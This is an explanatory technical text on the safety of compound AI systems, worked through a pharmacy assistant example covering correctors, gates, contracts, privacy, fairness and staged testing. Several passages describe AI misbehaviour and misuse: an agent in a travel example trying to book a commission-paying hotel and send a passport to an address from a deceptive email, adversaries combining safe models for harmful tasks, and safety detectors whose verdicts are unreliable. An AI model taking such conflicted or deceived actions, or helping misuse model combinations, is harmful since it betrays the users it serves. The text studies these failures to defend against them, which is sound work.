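Typed interfaces add little delay, and one would have prevented the pharmacy's reminder failure. But they can't detect a wrong dose in the right format. A quality gate can, but it adds 120 ms for every customer, more than four times the average delay from rewriting. Paul and Nandy suggest running these gates in the background, where they only log problems, unless the output is high-stakes. Dose advice is clearly high-stakes, so the pharmacy's gate should hold the answer until the check finishes.

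The pharmacy couldn't copy the thresholds from the experiment. The gate after the retriever required an average similarity of 0.62, which would have caught the rebuilt index. But the leaflets for 200 mg and 400 mg tablets are nearly identical, so the wrong one would easily pass. The circuit breaker was set to trigger after five failures in 30 seconds. The pharmacy writes 10,000 answers a day, an average of only 3.5 every 30 seconds, so the breaker might not trigger even if every answer were wrong.

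All of these effects come from one six-component test system running GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers introduced one fault for each type in their own taxonomy, and safeguards tend to do better against faults that their designers expected. Systems with three or more of the methods recovered in an average of 8.4 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes for those with only unstructured monitoring. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that this is a weak baseline, because many teams already retry failed calls with increasing pauses. A well-run system would therefore probably cut its recovery time by less than the 71% they report.

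## Which safety properties the whole system inherits

Containing failures limits the damage when a component goes wrong, but an operator may also want to guarantee something about the whole system, such as that no order will ever exceed three boxes. A property of one component is inherited if it also holds for the whole system. Some properties are inherited however badly the other components behave, while others are lost as soon as another component edits the output.

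### Rules that the last component enforces

A rule holds for the whole system if one component enforces it on every output and nothing alters the output afterwards. In the pharmacy, code directly in front of the tool executor rejects any order for more than three boxes. Even if the retriever, the upstream model and the corrector all failed, no larger order would go through.

The guarantee covers only what the code checks. Two orders of three boxes would each pass, so a limit of three boxes a week needs code that tracks earlier orders. The guarantee also no longer holds if a later component changes the order. A shipping program that merges orders to the same address could send six boxes in one parcel.

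Weng and colleagues studied how 40 agent systems handle models' replies and distinguished three kinds of rule by how strongly they are enforced. A prompt-only rule is an instruction to the model that no component verifies. For a code-checked rule, the program tests compliance, so the rule fails only if the test has a bug. A capability-bound rule can't fail, because the component has no means of breaking it. For example, an assistant without a refill tool can't place a wrong refill order. The operator can't build a guarantee on a prompt-only rule, but 67% of the constraints that developers put in the prompt were prompt-only.

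*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends code-checked rules to untrusted agents. Before each tool call, the agent has to supply a formal proof that the call follows the agreed rules, whatever the tool returns. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if it is correct. Checking a proof is easy even when it was hard for the agent to find.

In the worked example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family. The agent may spend at most €2,000, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and send the passport only to the consulate. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and later tries to send the passport to an address it found in an email. Neither call has a valid proof, so neither runs. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the conflict of interest or the deceptive email.

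The rules hold for any agent, but the family still has to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. The rules also have to match what the family means. A model chosen in advance rates the hotels, and if it gives a bad hotel an 8, the booking goes through, because the system inherits only the guarantee that the recorded rating is at least 7. Similarly, code in the pharmacy can guarantee that a dose is within the limit on the leaflet it received, but not that the dose is safe for this customer.

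### Bounding the corrector's failure rate

Most of what a corrector does is a matter of probability. Let F(x, y) be the probability that the corrector's output contains a harmful error when it receives request x and draft y. Suppose that F(x, y) is at most ε for every possible draft. The system's failure rate is the average of F over the drafts that the upstream model writes, so

Σ_y π(y | x) F(x, y) ≤ ε Σ_y π(y | x) = ε.

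The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible drafts add up to 1. The bound doesn't depend on the upstream model, so it would still hold if the operator replaced that model with a much worse one.

However, it is hard to make ε small enough to be useful. The pharmacy's corrector fails on 20% of bad drafts. Even if that rate held for each bad draft separately, ε would be 20%, ten times the error rate without a corrector. The bound also requires every draft to go through the corrector. With the gate, the detector misses 10% of bad drafts and the corrector fails on 20% of the other 90%, so the best possible bound rises to 28%. Code that checks a dose field against a limit can achieve an ε of zero, but only for that field.

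#### When ε is only an average

No one can test every possible draft. In practice, ε is the average failure rate on a sample of drafts from the current upstream model, and that average can change when the model does. Write π_old and π_new for the two models' probabilities and R for the largest ratio π_new ÷ π_old for any draft. The new failure rate is

Σ_y π_new F = Σ_y (π_new ÷ π_old) π_old F ≤ R ε.

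Suppose the pharmacy's drafts fall into three kinds and the corrector has a fixed failure rate on each. The figures here are invented and are not part of the running example.

| How the draft gives the dose | Old model | New model | Ratio | Corrector fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one plain sentence | 90% | 80% | 0.89 | 0.1% |
| In abbreviations | 9% | 10% | 1.11 | 1% |
| Spread over several sentences | 1% | 10% | 10 | 40% |

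With the old model, the average failure rate is 0.09% + 0.09% + 0.40% = 0.58%. With the new one, it is 0.08% + 0.10% + 4.00% = 4.18%, about seven times as high, although the corrector is the same. The bound is 10 × 0.58% = 5.8%. The rate would reach it only if all the failures came from the kind of draft whose share rose tenfold.

The bound is much less useful when applied to individual texts than to a few broad kinds of text. If the new model gives each of a draft's 160 tokens a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the ratio for that draft is 1.05¹⁶⁰, or about 2,450. An average failure rate of 0.05% would then allow a new rate above 100%, so the bound sets no limit. If the new model writes a draft that the old one never could, the ratio is infinite. Grouping drafts avoids these huge ratios, but it assumes that the corrector does as well on the new model's drafts in each group as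 it did on the old model's. The operator therefore cannot assume that an average measured on one model's drafts will hold for another's.

### Privacy that survives editing

Differential privacy carries over much more reliably. It limits how much any one person's data can affect an output. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the formal theory. A randomised procedure M has a privacy budget of b if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set of outputs S,

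Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^b × Pr[M(D′) in S].

The privacy literature usually writes ε for the budget b, but here ε already stands for the failure rate. Adding or removing one customer's records can make any result at most about 11% more likely with a budget of 0.1, and up to 2.7 times as likely with a budget of 1.

Further processing can't weaken this guarantee as long as it uses no additional private data. *Lecture 3*, a set of notes hosted by Boston University, calls this property post-processing. To prove it, let f be the editing step and T any set of edited outputs. The edited output is in T exactly when the original output is in the set of texts that f maps into T. The inequality already holds for that set, so it holds for T too. If the editing involves random choices, the same argument applies to each possible choice and therefore to their average.

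Suppose the pharmacy trains its upstream model on past customers' records with a method that has a privacy budget of 1. Every answer is then post-processing of the trained model, and so is every correction based on the answer and a public leaflet, so the budget stays at 1 no matter how many answers the system writes. This protects the customers in the training data, but not what a new customer types into the chat.

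A corrector that consults the private records uses more of the budget. *Hands-On Differential Privacy* (Cowan, Shoemate and Pereira, 2024) explains that the budgets of two private procedures run on the same data add up. If the corrector queries the customers' records through a procedure with a budget of 0.5, the total rises from 1 to 1.5. Ten such queries bring it to 6, at which point one person's data could make a result up to about 400 times as likely. If the corrector reads the records directly, with no added noise, there is no useful limit on how much one person's data can affect the result.

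*Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) treats the total privacy loss as a budget that a designer divides among the parts of a system. A larger share makes a part more accurate but leaves less for the others. The pharmacy might therefore give the whole budget to the upstream model and restrict the corrector to leaflets.

The corrector's training data can also use up the privacy budget. If pharmacists produce the training examples by correcting real conversations, the corrector's weights may contain information about the same customers. Its edits are then no longer just post-processing, even if it receives only the draft and a leaflet. The operator would have to train the corrector privately too and count that training toward the budget. In *SoK*, Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which models designed to preserve privacy leaked data when developers combined them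 with other software.

### Properties that a rewrite can remove

Many useful properties of a draft have no such protection. Even if the upstream model refuses dangerous requests, states its confidence accurately, cites its sources properly and marks its text as machine-written, the corrector can undo any of these without making an obvious mistake.

A refusal has no effect if a later component treats it as approval or as an unhelpful answer. Weng and colleagues found an example in STORM, a research assistant that uses a model to check whether a user's topic is appropriate. The prompt tells the model to reply "Yes." or "No.", but the code only tests whether the reply starts with "No", so it counts any other reply as approval, including "no" in lower case or "I can't help with that". A corrector can make a similar mistake. For example, the pharmacy's upstream model might decline to give a dose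 because the customer mentioned kidney disease earlier in the conversation. A corrector that receives only the last question and the leaflet may judge the refusal unhelpful and fill in the standard dose.

Calibrated uncertainty disappears because the corrector changes how often the answers are right. Suppose a calibrated model gives some answers with 70% confidence, and all of them go through the pharmacy's corrector, with its repair rate of 80% and damage rate of 3%. The share of right answers becomes

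0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.80 ≈ 92%,

so the stated 70% is now far too low. For answers with 99% confidence, the same calculation gives about 97%, so the stated confidence is too high. The operator would have to recalibrate the scores on corrected answers. If the answer expresses its confidence in words, the corrector can also simply delete "probably".

Citations can become unfaithful when the corrector moves text around. Suppose a draft reads "Take it with food [L2]. Avoid alcohol [L4]." The corrector shortens this to "Take it with food and avoid alcohol [L2]." Both pieces of advice are right and L2 is a real passage, but L2 doesn't mention alcohol.

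A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds so that software can later recognise machine-written text. In one common design, a secret key determines which half of the vocabulary is marked at each step, and the model chooses marked tokens more often than chance. Suppose 120 of the 160 tokens in a draft are marked, when chance would give 80. That is 6.3 standard deviations above chance, which is very strong evidence of a watermark. If a corrector without the key replaces half of the tokens, about 100 marked tokens remain and the excess falls to 3.2 standard deviations. Rewriting everything removes the watermark. A corrector that edits lightly preserves most of it. Replacing ten tokens, for example, lowers the excess only to about 5.9 standard deviations, though the loss is somewhat larger in designs where each token's mark depends on the tokens before it.

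### Fair components can make an unfair system

Fairness can disappear even when no component edits another's output. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, start from individual fairness, which requires people who are similar for some purpose to have similar chances of a good result. If p_u and p_v are two people's chances and D(u, v) measures how much they differ for that purpose, then

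|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v).

Their main example is online advertising. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement 80% of the time. A household goods shop bids for one of them, a new parent, 50% of the time and for the other 10% of the time. Each advertiser is fair for its own purpose, since the employer treats both people equally and the parent is more likely to buy household goods. But the shop pays more, so it wins whenever both bid. The parent therefore sees the job advertisement 0.50 × 0.80 = 40% of the time, while the other person sees it 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of the time.

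Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks on which people differ, there are fair classifiers that become unfair when they compete, whatever rule decides the winner. Their remedy is to pick one advertiser at random and then run only that advertiser's classifier. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, each person sees the job advertisement 40% of the time. This is fair, but it doesn't help the parent, and the advertisers reach fewer people overall.

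The same paper examines systems in which one success is enough, such as applying to several colleges. The pharmacy's repair loop works this way. Suppose a single attempt repairs 10% of bad drafts for customers who write in a rare dialect and 20% for customers who write in a slightly more common one. After two independent attempts, the rates are 19% and 36%, so the gap grows from 10 to 17 percentage points. Dwork and Ilvento prove that adding an attempt can't make a fair system unfair if everyone has at least an even chance of success both in the original system and on the added attempt. With rates of 80% and 90%, for example, a second attempt narrows the gap from 10 points to 3.

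Comparing averages between groups can be misleading. Suppose the corrector repairs 75% of bad drafts for everyone in group B. In group A, it repairs 100% for half the people and 50% for the other half, so the average is also 75%. After two attempts, the averages are 93.75% for B and 87.5% for A. The averages are no longer equal, but nobody's chances have fallen and individuals' chances are closer together than before.

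Equal averages can also hide a problem. In the advertising example, the employer could bid more for women until men and women saw equally many job advertisements. The extra advertisements would mostly reach women without children, because the shop would still outbid the employer for mothers. Similarly, the pharmacy could have equal error rates for men and women but a much higher rate for pregnant customers. Testing the components separately can't show whether the system is fair, so the operator has to compare the final answers that different customers receive.

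### Safe parts that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a general proof that safe components can form an unsafe system. It describes a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules for which capabilities together make another possible. A set is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden capability.

The smallest case has two capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden capability f, and one rule: u₁ and u₂ together produce f. In the pharmacy, u₁ could be finding a customer's order numbers from a name, and u₂ could be listing the medicines in an order from its number. The forbidden capability would be finding out which medicines a named person takes. The proof is as follows:

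1. A component with only u₁ can't apply the rule, so it never reaches f and is safe.
2. A component with only u₂ can't apply the rule either, so it is also safe.
3. A system with both components can apply the rule, so it reaches f and is unsafe.

The rule has to require two capabilities at once. If every rule needed only one, anything the combined system could reach would already be within reach of one of its components.

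Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new. Logicians and researchers of concurrent systems already knew of the effect, and security specialists have studied combinations of permissions for decades. The paper adds an application to AI agents and methods for checking them, on which Spera has a provisional patent.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that safe components always form a safe system, but it doesn't show that any particular system is unsafe. Given a complete list of capabilities and rules, an algorithm in the paper can quickly work out everything the system could do. If the pharmacy found the problem above, it could remove one of the lookups. In this framework, removing a capability never makes a safe system unsafe.

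Writing a complete list of rules is much harder, because a missing rule could make a dangerous system look safe. The framework also cannot represent prevention. In it, adding a component can only add to what the system can reach, so a gate or corrector that stops the last step doesn't count as making the system safer. In the pharmacy, code that checked the customer's identity before releasing a list of medicines would break the dangerous combination, if every such list had to pass through it.

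Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks to find out how common joint dependencies are. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed two or more capabilities at once, as when booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The rate was 47.4% in the first benchmark and 36.5% in the second. These are ordinary dependencies, and the paper doesn't measure how many could lead to anything forbidden. An automated rule identified the dependencies in the first benchmark. Two people who labeled a tenth of those records by hand mostly agreed with each other, but their agreement doesn't show how often the rule was right. Tests on two more benchmarks were still pending.

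Unsafe combinations can also arise from text alone. Suppose one component advises a customer about a headache, another advises the same customer about a cold, and a third merges the two answers. Each answer gives a correct dose, but if both products contain the same painkiller, the merged answer recommends an overdose. A corrector that checks each answer against the product's leaflet would find nothing wrong, so it has to check the merged answer.

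Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) prove in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* that combining the outputs of several copies of one model can give results that no prompt could get from a single copy. They also identify combinations that never add anything. The proof uses a simplified model of prompting, and the experiment was a toy task of compiling reference lists. Still, an operator can't assume that a limit observed in one copy applies to a system that merges the outputs of several.

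People can also combine models from different operators' systems. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse two models together for tasks that neither would complete alone. On one kind of task, the best-known pairing succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model exceeded 3% by itself. The models are now old and another model judged the results, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A corrector on the more capable model would have had nothing to correct, because each of that model's answers was harmless when judged separately.

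### Contracts between components

Engineers have a method for reasoning about combinations, called assume-guarantee contracts. For each component, a contract states what the component needs from its surroundings and what it will do if it gets that. The pharmacy could use these contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | The order history has the right medicine and strength | The leaflet matches both |
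| Corrector | The leaflet matches the customer's medicine | The dose in the answer is within the leaflet's limit |
| Delivery code | The dose in the answer is within the limit | The customer receives the answer unchanged |

The contracts fit together if each component's guarantee satisfies the next component's assumptions. They also help locate faults. In the earlier case of the 200 mg leaflet, the corrector met its guarantee but its assumption was false, so improving the corrector wouldn't have helped.

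*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes software that checks such contracts against an agent's sequence of tool calls as it works. The paper distinguishes assumptions from triggers. A refund request is a trigger because the agent doesn't assume one will arrive, but has a duty to fulfil if one does. In the pharmacy, a refill request would trigger a duty to ask for confirmation before placing the order. The software treats a contract as active until either side of it has permanently failed, even if a duty is still outstanding.

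#### Contracts with probabilities

A language model can rarely guarantee anything outright, so Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose contracts that hold with a given probability. Suppose the pharmacy's three guarantees hold in 99%, 98% and 99.9% of cases. At least one then fails in at most 3.1% of cases (1% + 2% + 0.1%), so all three hold in at least 96.9%, even if the failures are related.

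An exact figure requires conditional probabilities:

P(all hold) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two).

To use this formula, the operator would measure the corrector's success only on cases where the retriever returned the right leaflet.

Another of the paper's formulas is wrong and could give an operator false confidence. It is supposed to improve on the 96.9% kind of bound by adding back the probability that each pair of components fails together. Suppose all three components fail together in 10% of cases and never fail otherwise. The formula then gives

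0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 3 × 0.1 = 1,

which would guarantee safety in every case, when the true figure is 90%. The formula leaves out the cases where all three fail at once, and these are more likely when the components share a language model.

Shared failures do less harm here than between redundant detectors. When the system needs every guarantee to hold, failures that fall on the same answers spoil fewer answers than the same number spread over different ones.

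#### Why language models make contracts difficult

It's easy to state what a language model should do, but much harder to state it so that a program can check it. A program can check that "the quantity is at most three", but deciding whether "the answer keeps all useful advice" requires judgement. Assumptions about a component's inputs are just as hard to specify. A contract for a pump can specify a range of pressures, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far a customer's wording is from the wordings in the tests. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees to weaken gradually as inputs move away from what a component assumes, but they acknowledge that no suitable measure of distance exists yet for the meaning of text.

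The probabilities are also difficult to estimate. Each of an agent's steps depends on earlier ones, so a hundred steps from one conversation provide less evidence than a hundred independent tests. When the model changes, the contracts can stay the same, but the operator has to measure the probabilities again. Bencomo, Cabot and colleagues (2024) describe a more basic obstacle. Existing methods of safety assurance rely on simple, reliable descriptions of each component, and learned components are often black boxes with no such description.

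Developers' current practice falls well short of complete contracts. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where a program calls a language model. One AI agent inferred the rules each place needed from only a description of its purpose, another extracted the rules the code enforced, and people reviewed the results. The programs had checks both before and after the call in 82% of places, but only 5.3% of places enforced every rule the first agent considered necessary. That is a demanding standard, and most of the gaps didn't lead to a security problem.

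The researchers traced 114 gaps to 60 distinct weaknesses and triggered 38 of them. In all 38 cases, a small code change that enforced the missing rule stopped the problem. So the pharmacy can benefit from contracts without having one for everything its language models do. It can start with the rules that code can enforce, such as order limits and matching tablet strengths, and use measured error rates for the rest.

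## Testing and maintaining the whole system

An operator has to measure error rates on the whole system, because components that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. In another incident that Paul and Nandy describe, a rebuilt index made the answers worse for eleven days while every health check passed.

### The test, step by step

1. Collect requests that match real traffic, and keep them apart from every example used for training or tuning.
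2. Fix the version of every component, and write down what result would count as a pass.
3. Run the upstream model once on each request and save the draft. Release the draft unchanged in one version of the system, and send the same draft through the detector, corrector and final check in the other.
4. Compare the two outputs for each request. Count repaired, missed and newly damaged drafts separately.
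5. Run complete conversations through both versions, with a dummy order system in place of the real one. Record delay, usefulness and whether the right order went through.
6. Have pharmacists judge a sample without knowing which version wrote each answer. An evaluator that guided the corrector's rewrites shouldn't grade them.

The saved drafts matter because rerunning the upstream model would produce different text, and the difference could be mistaken for an effect of the corrector. Step 5, however, needs fresh runs because a corrected answer changes what the customer asks next.

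Test data is harder to keep separate when the operator tries several prompts and keeps the best. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses one part of the data to write candidate prompts, another to choose among them and put a limit on the miss rate, and a third only for the final evaluation.

The table shows what the pharmacy might find with 10,000 requests, of which 1,000 ask for a refill. The system makes one repair attempt and quotes the leaflet if the rewrite fails the final check. The detector and the final check take 36 ms each. The error counts follow from the pharmacy's earlier figures, but the rows on lost advice and orders are newly invented.

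| Result | Without corrector | With corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts repaired | 0 | 144 |
| Bad drafts replaced by a leaflet quotation | 0 | 32 |
| Bad drafts that reached the customer still wrong | 200 | 24 |
| Sound drafts newly damaged | 0 | 3 (the final check stopped all 3) |
| Sound drafts that lost useful advice | 0 | 12 |
| First visible text | Almost at once | 2.04 s |
| Completion, 99th percentile | 2.0 s | 3.07 s |
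| Correct refill orders placed | 960 | 951 |
| Wrong refill orders placed | 12 | 2 |

The detector missed 20 of the 24 remaining errors, and the final check passed four bad rewrites, so the next improvement should be to the detector. The system also places nine fewer correct orders because it holds more of them for a pharmacist. That may be a worthwhile trade-off if the pharmacist releases them within the hour, but not if customers run out of tablets over a weekend.

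The table assumes that pharmacists judged all 10,000 drafts. It would take much less time to read the 278 flagged drafts with their rewrites, plus a random 1,000 of the 9,722 that the detector released. But only about two of those 1,000 would be bad, and from two cases the operator could conclude only that the detector missed between 2 and 70 bad drafts. Adding real errors from past conversations gives a better estimate of the miss rate. But if the detector missed 20 of 200 bad drafts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%.

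Comparing two versions of a corrector takes similar care. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) counts the test items that a change improves and the ones it makes worse. Items with the same result either way don't help show which version is better. Suppose a new corrector fixes nine answers that the old one got wrong and spoils three that it got right. If the two were equally good, the new one would do at least this well about 7% of the time, so the operator has little reason to switch yet.

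### How many tests a claim needs

If the true failure rate is q, the chance that N independent trials all succeed is (1 − q)^N. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

Mandap and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* that the limit drops below 0.1% at 2,995 trials. Medical researchers approximate the limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials.

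| Upper limit on the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These figures are for 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact formula over the shortcut partly because it works at any confidence level. At 99%, a limit of 0.1% takes 4,603 trials.

The pharmacy couldn't claim a harmful error rate below 0.1%, because its rate is 0.24% and 3,000 answers would contain about seven harmful errors. It might be able to make that claim about a rarer error, such as naming the wrong medicine, but a single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit on that error's rate to about 0.16%.

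The formula also holds only if the trials are independent, so 100 rewordings of each of 30 questions don't count as 3,000 trials. Mandap and colleagues add that the number of trials has to be fixed in advance. An operator who stops early because the results look good needs a different method. Repeating the test until the system passes is also misleading. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass a 2,995-trial test only 5% of the time, but would have a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests.

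A test can report no failures because the reviewers missed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the pharmacy's reviewers notice only 80% of harmful errors, 3,000 trials without a reported failure support an upper limit of 0.125% on the failure rate, not 0.1%.

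The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. The upper limit for a small group of customers can therefore be far higher than the overall one. If 60 of the 3,000 requests came from pregnant customers, the upper limit for them is 5%.

All of this holds only for requests like those in the test. Suppose 2% of customers start asking about a medicine that the test didn't cover. In the worst case, the system fails on all those requests, and a limit of 0.1% becomes about 2.1%.

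### Releasing the corrector in stages

No test set covers everything customers will ask, so the next step is to run the corrector in shadow mode on live traffic. The corrector rewrites real drafts and the system logs the rewrites, but customers still get answers from the existing version. The shadow version must not place orders or write to memory. The operator also needs a plan for what to do if the log shows that the live system has just sent a customer an answer containing a dangerous dose.

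*A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco releases new versions of its detectors. Engineers never change a version that customers already use. They install the new one beside it and compare the two on stored prompts. After fixing systematic errors, they run the new version in shadow mode and then move customers over gradually. The process takes days to weeks. They decide whether to go ahead based on changes in the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks caught and the share of traffic flagged. The paper doesn't measure how many bad releases this prevents.

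*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured a staged process, though on a simulated robot arm. Shadow running revealed 40% of the regressions that sandbox tests had missed. Installing every upgrade at once gave slightly better task success (72.9% against 67.4%), but by the sixth round 60% of its activations were unsafe, while the staged process had no unsafe activations. Returning to the old version worked in only 79.8% of the cases where behaviour drifted after release, so an operator should rehearse it before relying on it. In the pharmacy, going back also wouldn't remove wrong notes that the new version had saved.

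The next step after shadow mode is a canary release, in which a small share of customers get the new version. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. At 10,000 answers a day, 5% for two days is 1,000 answers, which would contain two or three harmful errors. If the new version doubled the error rate, there would be about five, an increase the operator could easily attribute to chance. A canary release of this size can reveal crashes, slow answers and broken formats, but not a modest rise in rare errors.

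*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that traffic can also change during the release. If a team compares this week's canary with last week's average, it could mistake the effects of a flu outbreak for effects of the corrector. It's better to assign customers to the two versions at random over the same days. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends setting the criteria for stopping before anyone is tempted to explain away a bad result.

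### Which changes need a new test

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Upstream model | The full comparison, with drafts from the new model |
| Any component's prompt | The full comparison, including formats that later components read |
| Retriever, index or embedding model | How often the right leaflet comes back, then the full comparison |
| Policy or leaflet | Cases on both sides of the new limit, old notes in memory, and a sample of ordinary requests |
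| Detector, corrector or final check | The full comparison on saved drafts, then complete conversations |

The operator should also rerun a fixed set of requests on a schedule, because a rented model can change without notice. In a small manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests that the provider may have changed the model without announcing it, though randomness in the model's output could also explain the failure.

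If a change goes wrong, restoring the old model may not be enough, because it can leave a combination nobody has tested, such as an old corrector with a new index. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) advises recording everything a release depends on and restoring it all together.

### When nobody may read the traffic

Shadow mode assumes that someone can read the logs, but many operators promise customers that no employee will. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, try to estimate how well a detector works under that promise. A separate model receives the text x and the detector's verdict ŷ, and estimates the probability that the verdict matches the true label y:

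c(x, ŷ) = P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ).

It learns this from labeled public data and doesn't need access to the detector's internals. The researchers used 13 datasets of harmful requests, attacks and ordinary prompts. They trained on 12, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset, so every test used an unfamiliar kind of text.

The simplest alternative is to trust every verdict, which is as accurate as the detector itself. The table compares this with the best prompted version of GPT-5.4, the best small fine-tuned model, and a classifier that receives only a noisy fingerprint of the text. The classifier is for cases where neither people nor models may read the original.

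| Detector | Trust every verdict | GPT-5.4 with examples | Fine-tuned model | Fingerprint only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% | 76% | 72% |

These gains are large, but they are averages over very different datasets. With Qwen3Guard, the best GPT-5.4 version did better than trusting every verdict on only six of the 13 datasets.

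The estimated probabilities were also poorly calibrated. Even in the best case, they differed from the actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. An operator therefore can't average them to find out how often the detector is right, which is the figure most operators would want.

The models' scores work better for ranking verdicts. With the best models, an operator can accept the highest-scoring 24% to 36% of verdicts before the error rate among them reaches 10%. The rest could go to a stronger automated evaluator. These results cover only the smaller models because GPT-5.4 returned verdicts without probabilities.

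I would be cautious about using it in the pharmacy.

The pharmacy's detector is right about 98.8% of drafts, so trusting all its verdicts would work much better than relying on a model that judged them with 84% accuracy. Faulkner and colleagues also found that the gains shrank as the detector improved. They tested three open detectors in place of commercial ones and didn't test rewriting, so their results don't show whether such a model could recognise a bad correction.

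### Tuning the corrector alone or the whole system

Once the tests show where the system fails, the operator can retrain the corrector alone or train several components together. Joint training is difficult because the upstream model passes text to the corrector, and backpropagation, the usual training method, can't trace errors back through a choice of words.

*Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts direct preference optimization (DPO) to this problem in a method called SysDPO. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers so that the preferred one becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. SysDPO applies this to the output of the whole system. The probability of a final answer is the same sum over possible drafts as in the argument for Aligner's loss. SysDPO approximates that sum with a few likely but different drafts, and two were enough.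 Training can then adjust both models.

The test used two copies of a small model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, one to answer and the other to refine the answer. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained pair's final answers with the preferred answers in a public dataset and with the untrained pair's final answers.

| What they trained | Wins against preferred answers | Wins against the untrained pair |
|---|---|---|
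| Nothing (prompts only) | 12.8% | – |
| Each model separately | 16.6% | 57.3% |
| Only the answering model | 16.0% | 60.4% |
| Only the refining model | 18.1% | 63.9% |
| Both together | 19.8% | 66.4% |

Training only the refining model, which corresponds to the corrector, gave about three quarters of the gain from training both models (5.3 of 7.0 points). The test had 193 questions, so the remaining 1.7 points are about three answers and could be chance. The experiment measured general answer quality, not safety.

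Training an earlier component can help more than training the last one. Wang and colleagues also paired a language model with an image generator and asked for sequences of images, such as a cat getting angrier. The images came out in the right order 32% of the time before training, 38% after training only the image generator, 65% after training only the language model and 73% after training both.

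Joint training also rewards a good final answer regardless of the draft, so the upstream model could come to rely on the corrector. Its drafts might then be less safe, and they would go out uncorrected if the corrector broke and the system failed open. Joint training requires the weights of both models, and replacing either one means training again. The pharmacy should therefore start with the corrector. *Optimas* (2025) offers a compromise for rented models. It gives each component its own score that tracks the performance of the whole system, so the operator can adjust a prompt or a choice of model separately.

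Choosing better models may help more than training. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) picked a model for each component from a pool of ten. On four public tests, the resulting systems scored 5 to 9 percentage points higher than the best single model used for every component. The paper's headline gain of 70 points comes from an artificial task in which one model was good at finding a question in a table and another at answering it.

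That task does show why changing one component at a time can fail. With GPT-4o mini in both positions, replacing either copy alone did not improve accuracy, but replacing both with the right models made it perfect. Having another model judge each component's own work got around this problem. In the pharmacy, a better corrector could look useless while the retriever keeps fetching the wrong leaflet, so the operator should also test the corrector with the right leaflet supplied by hand.

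### Retraining the upstream model on corrected answers

A working corrector produces training data for the upstream model. Each rewrite gives a request, a worse answer and a better one, which is what preference training needs. Ji and colleagues tried this on Alpaca2-7B for three rounds, each time using a corrector to rewrite the model's answers and then training the model to prefer the rewrites. Both safety and helpfulness improved every round. Three rounds of ordinary preference training on the original data improved helpfulness but left the answers unsafe. The advantage probably comes from correcting the model's own current answers, since a fixed dataset gradually stops resembling what the model writes.

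The training method matters a great deal. In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on corrected answers in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate the corrected answer; DPO; and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a second model to score answers. The table shows average net win rates over the original model on the two safety datasets.

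| Model and method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, imitation | +14.0% | +63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, RLHF | −38.9% | +62.6% |
| Alpaca-7B, DPO | −51.3% | +57.1% |
| Alpaca2-13B, imitation | +28.4% | +59.6% |
| Alpaca2-13B, RLHF | +21.6% | +43.9% |
| Alpaca2-13B, DPO | −9.6% | +68.4% |

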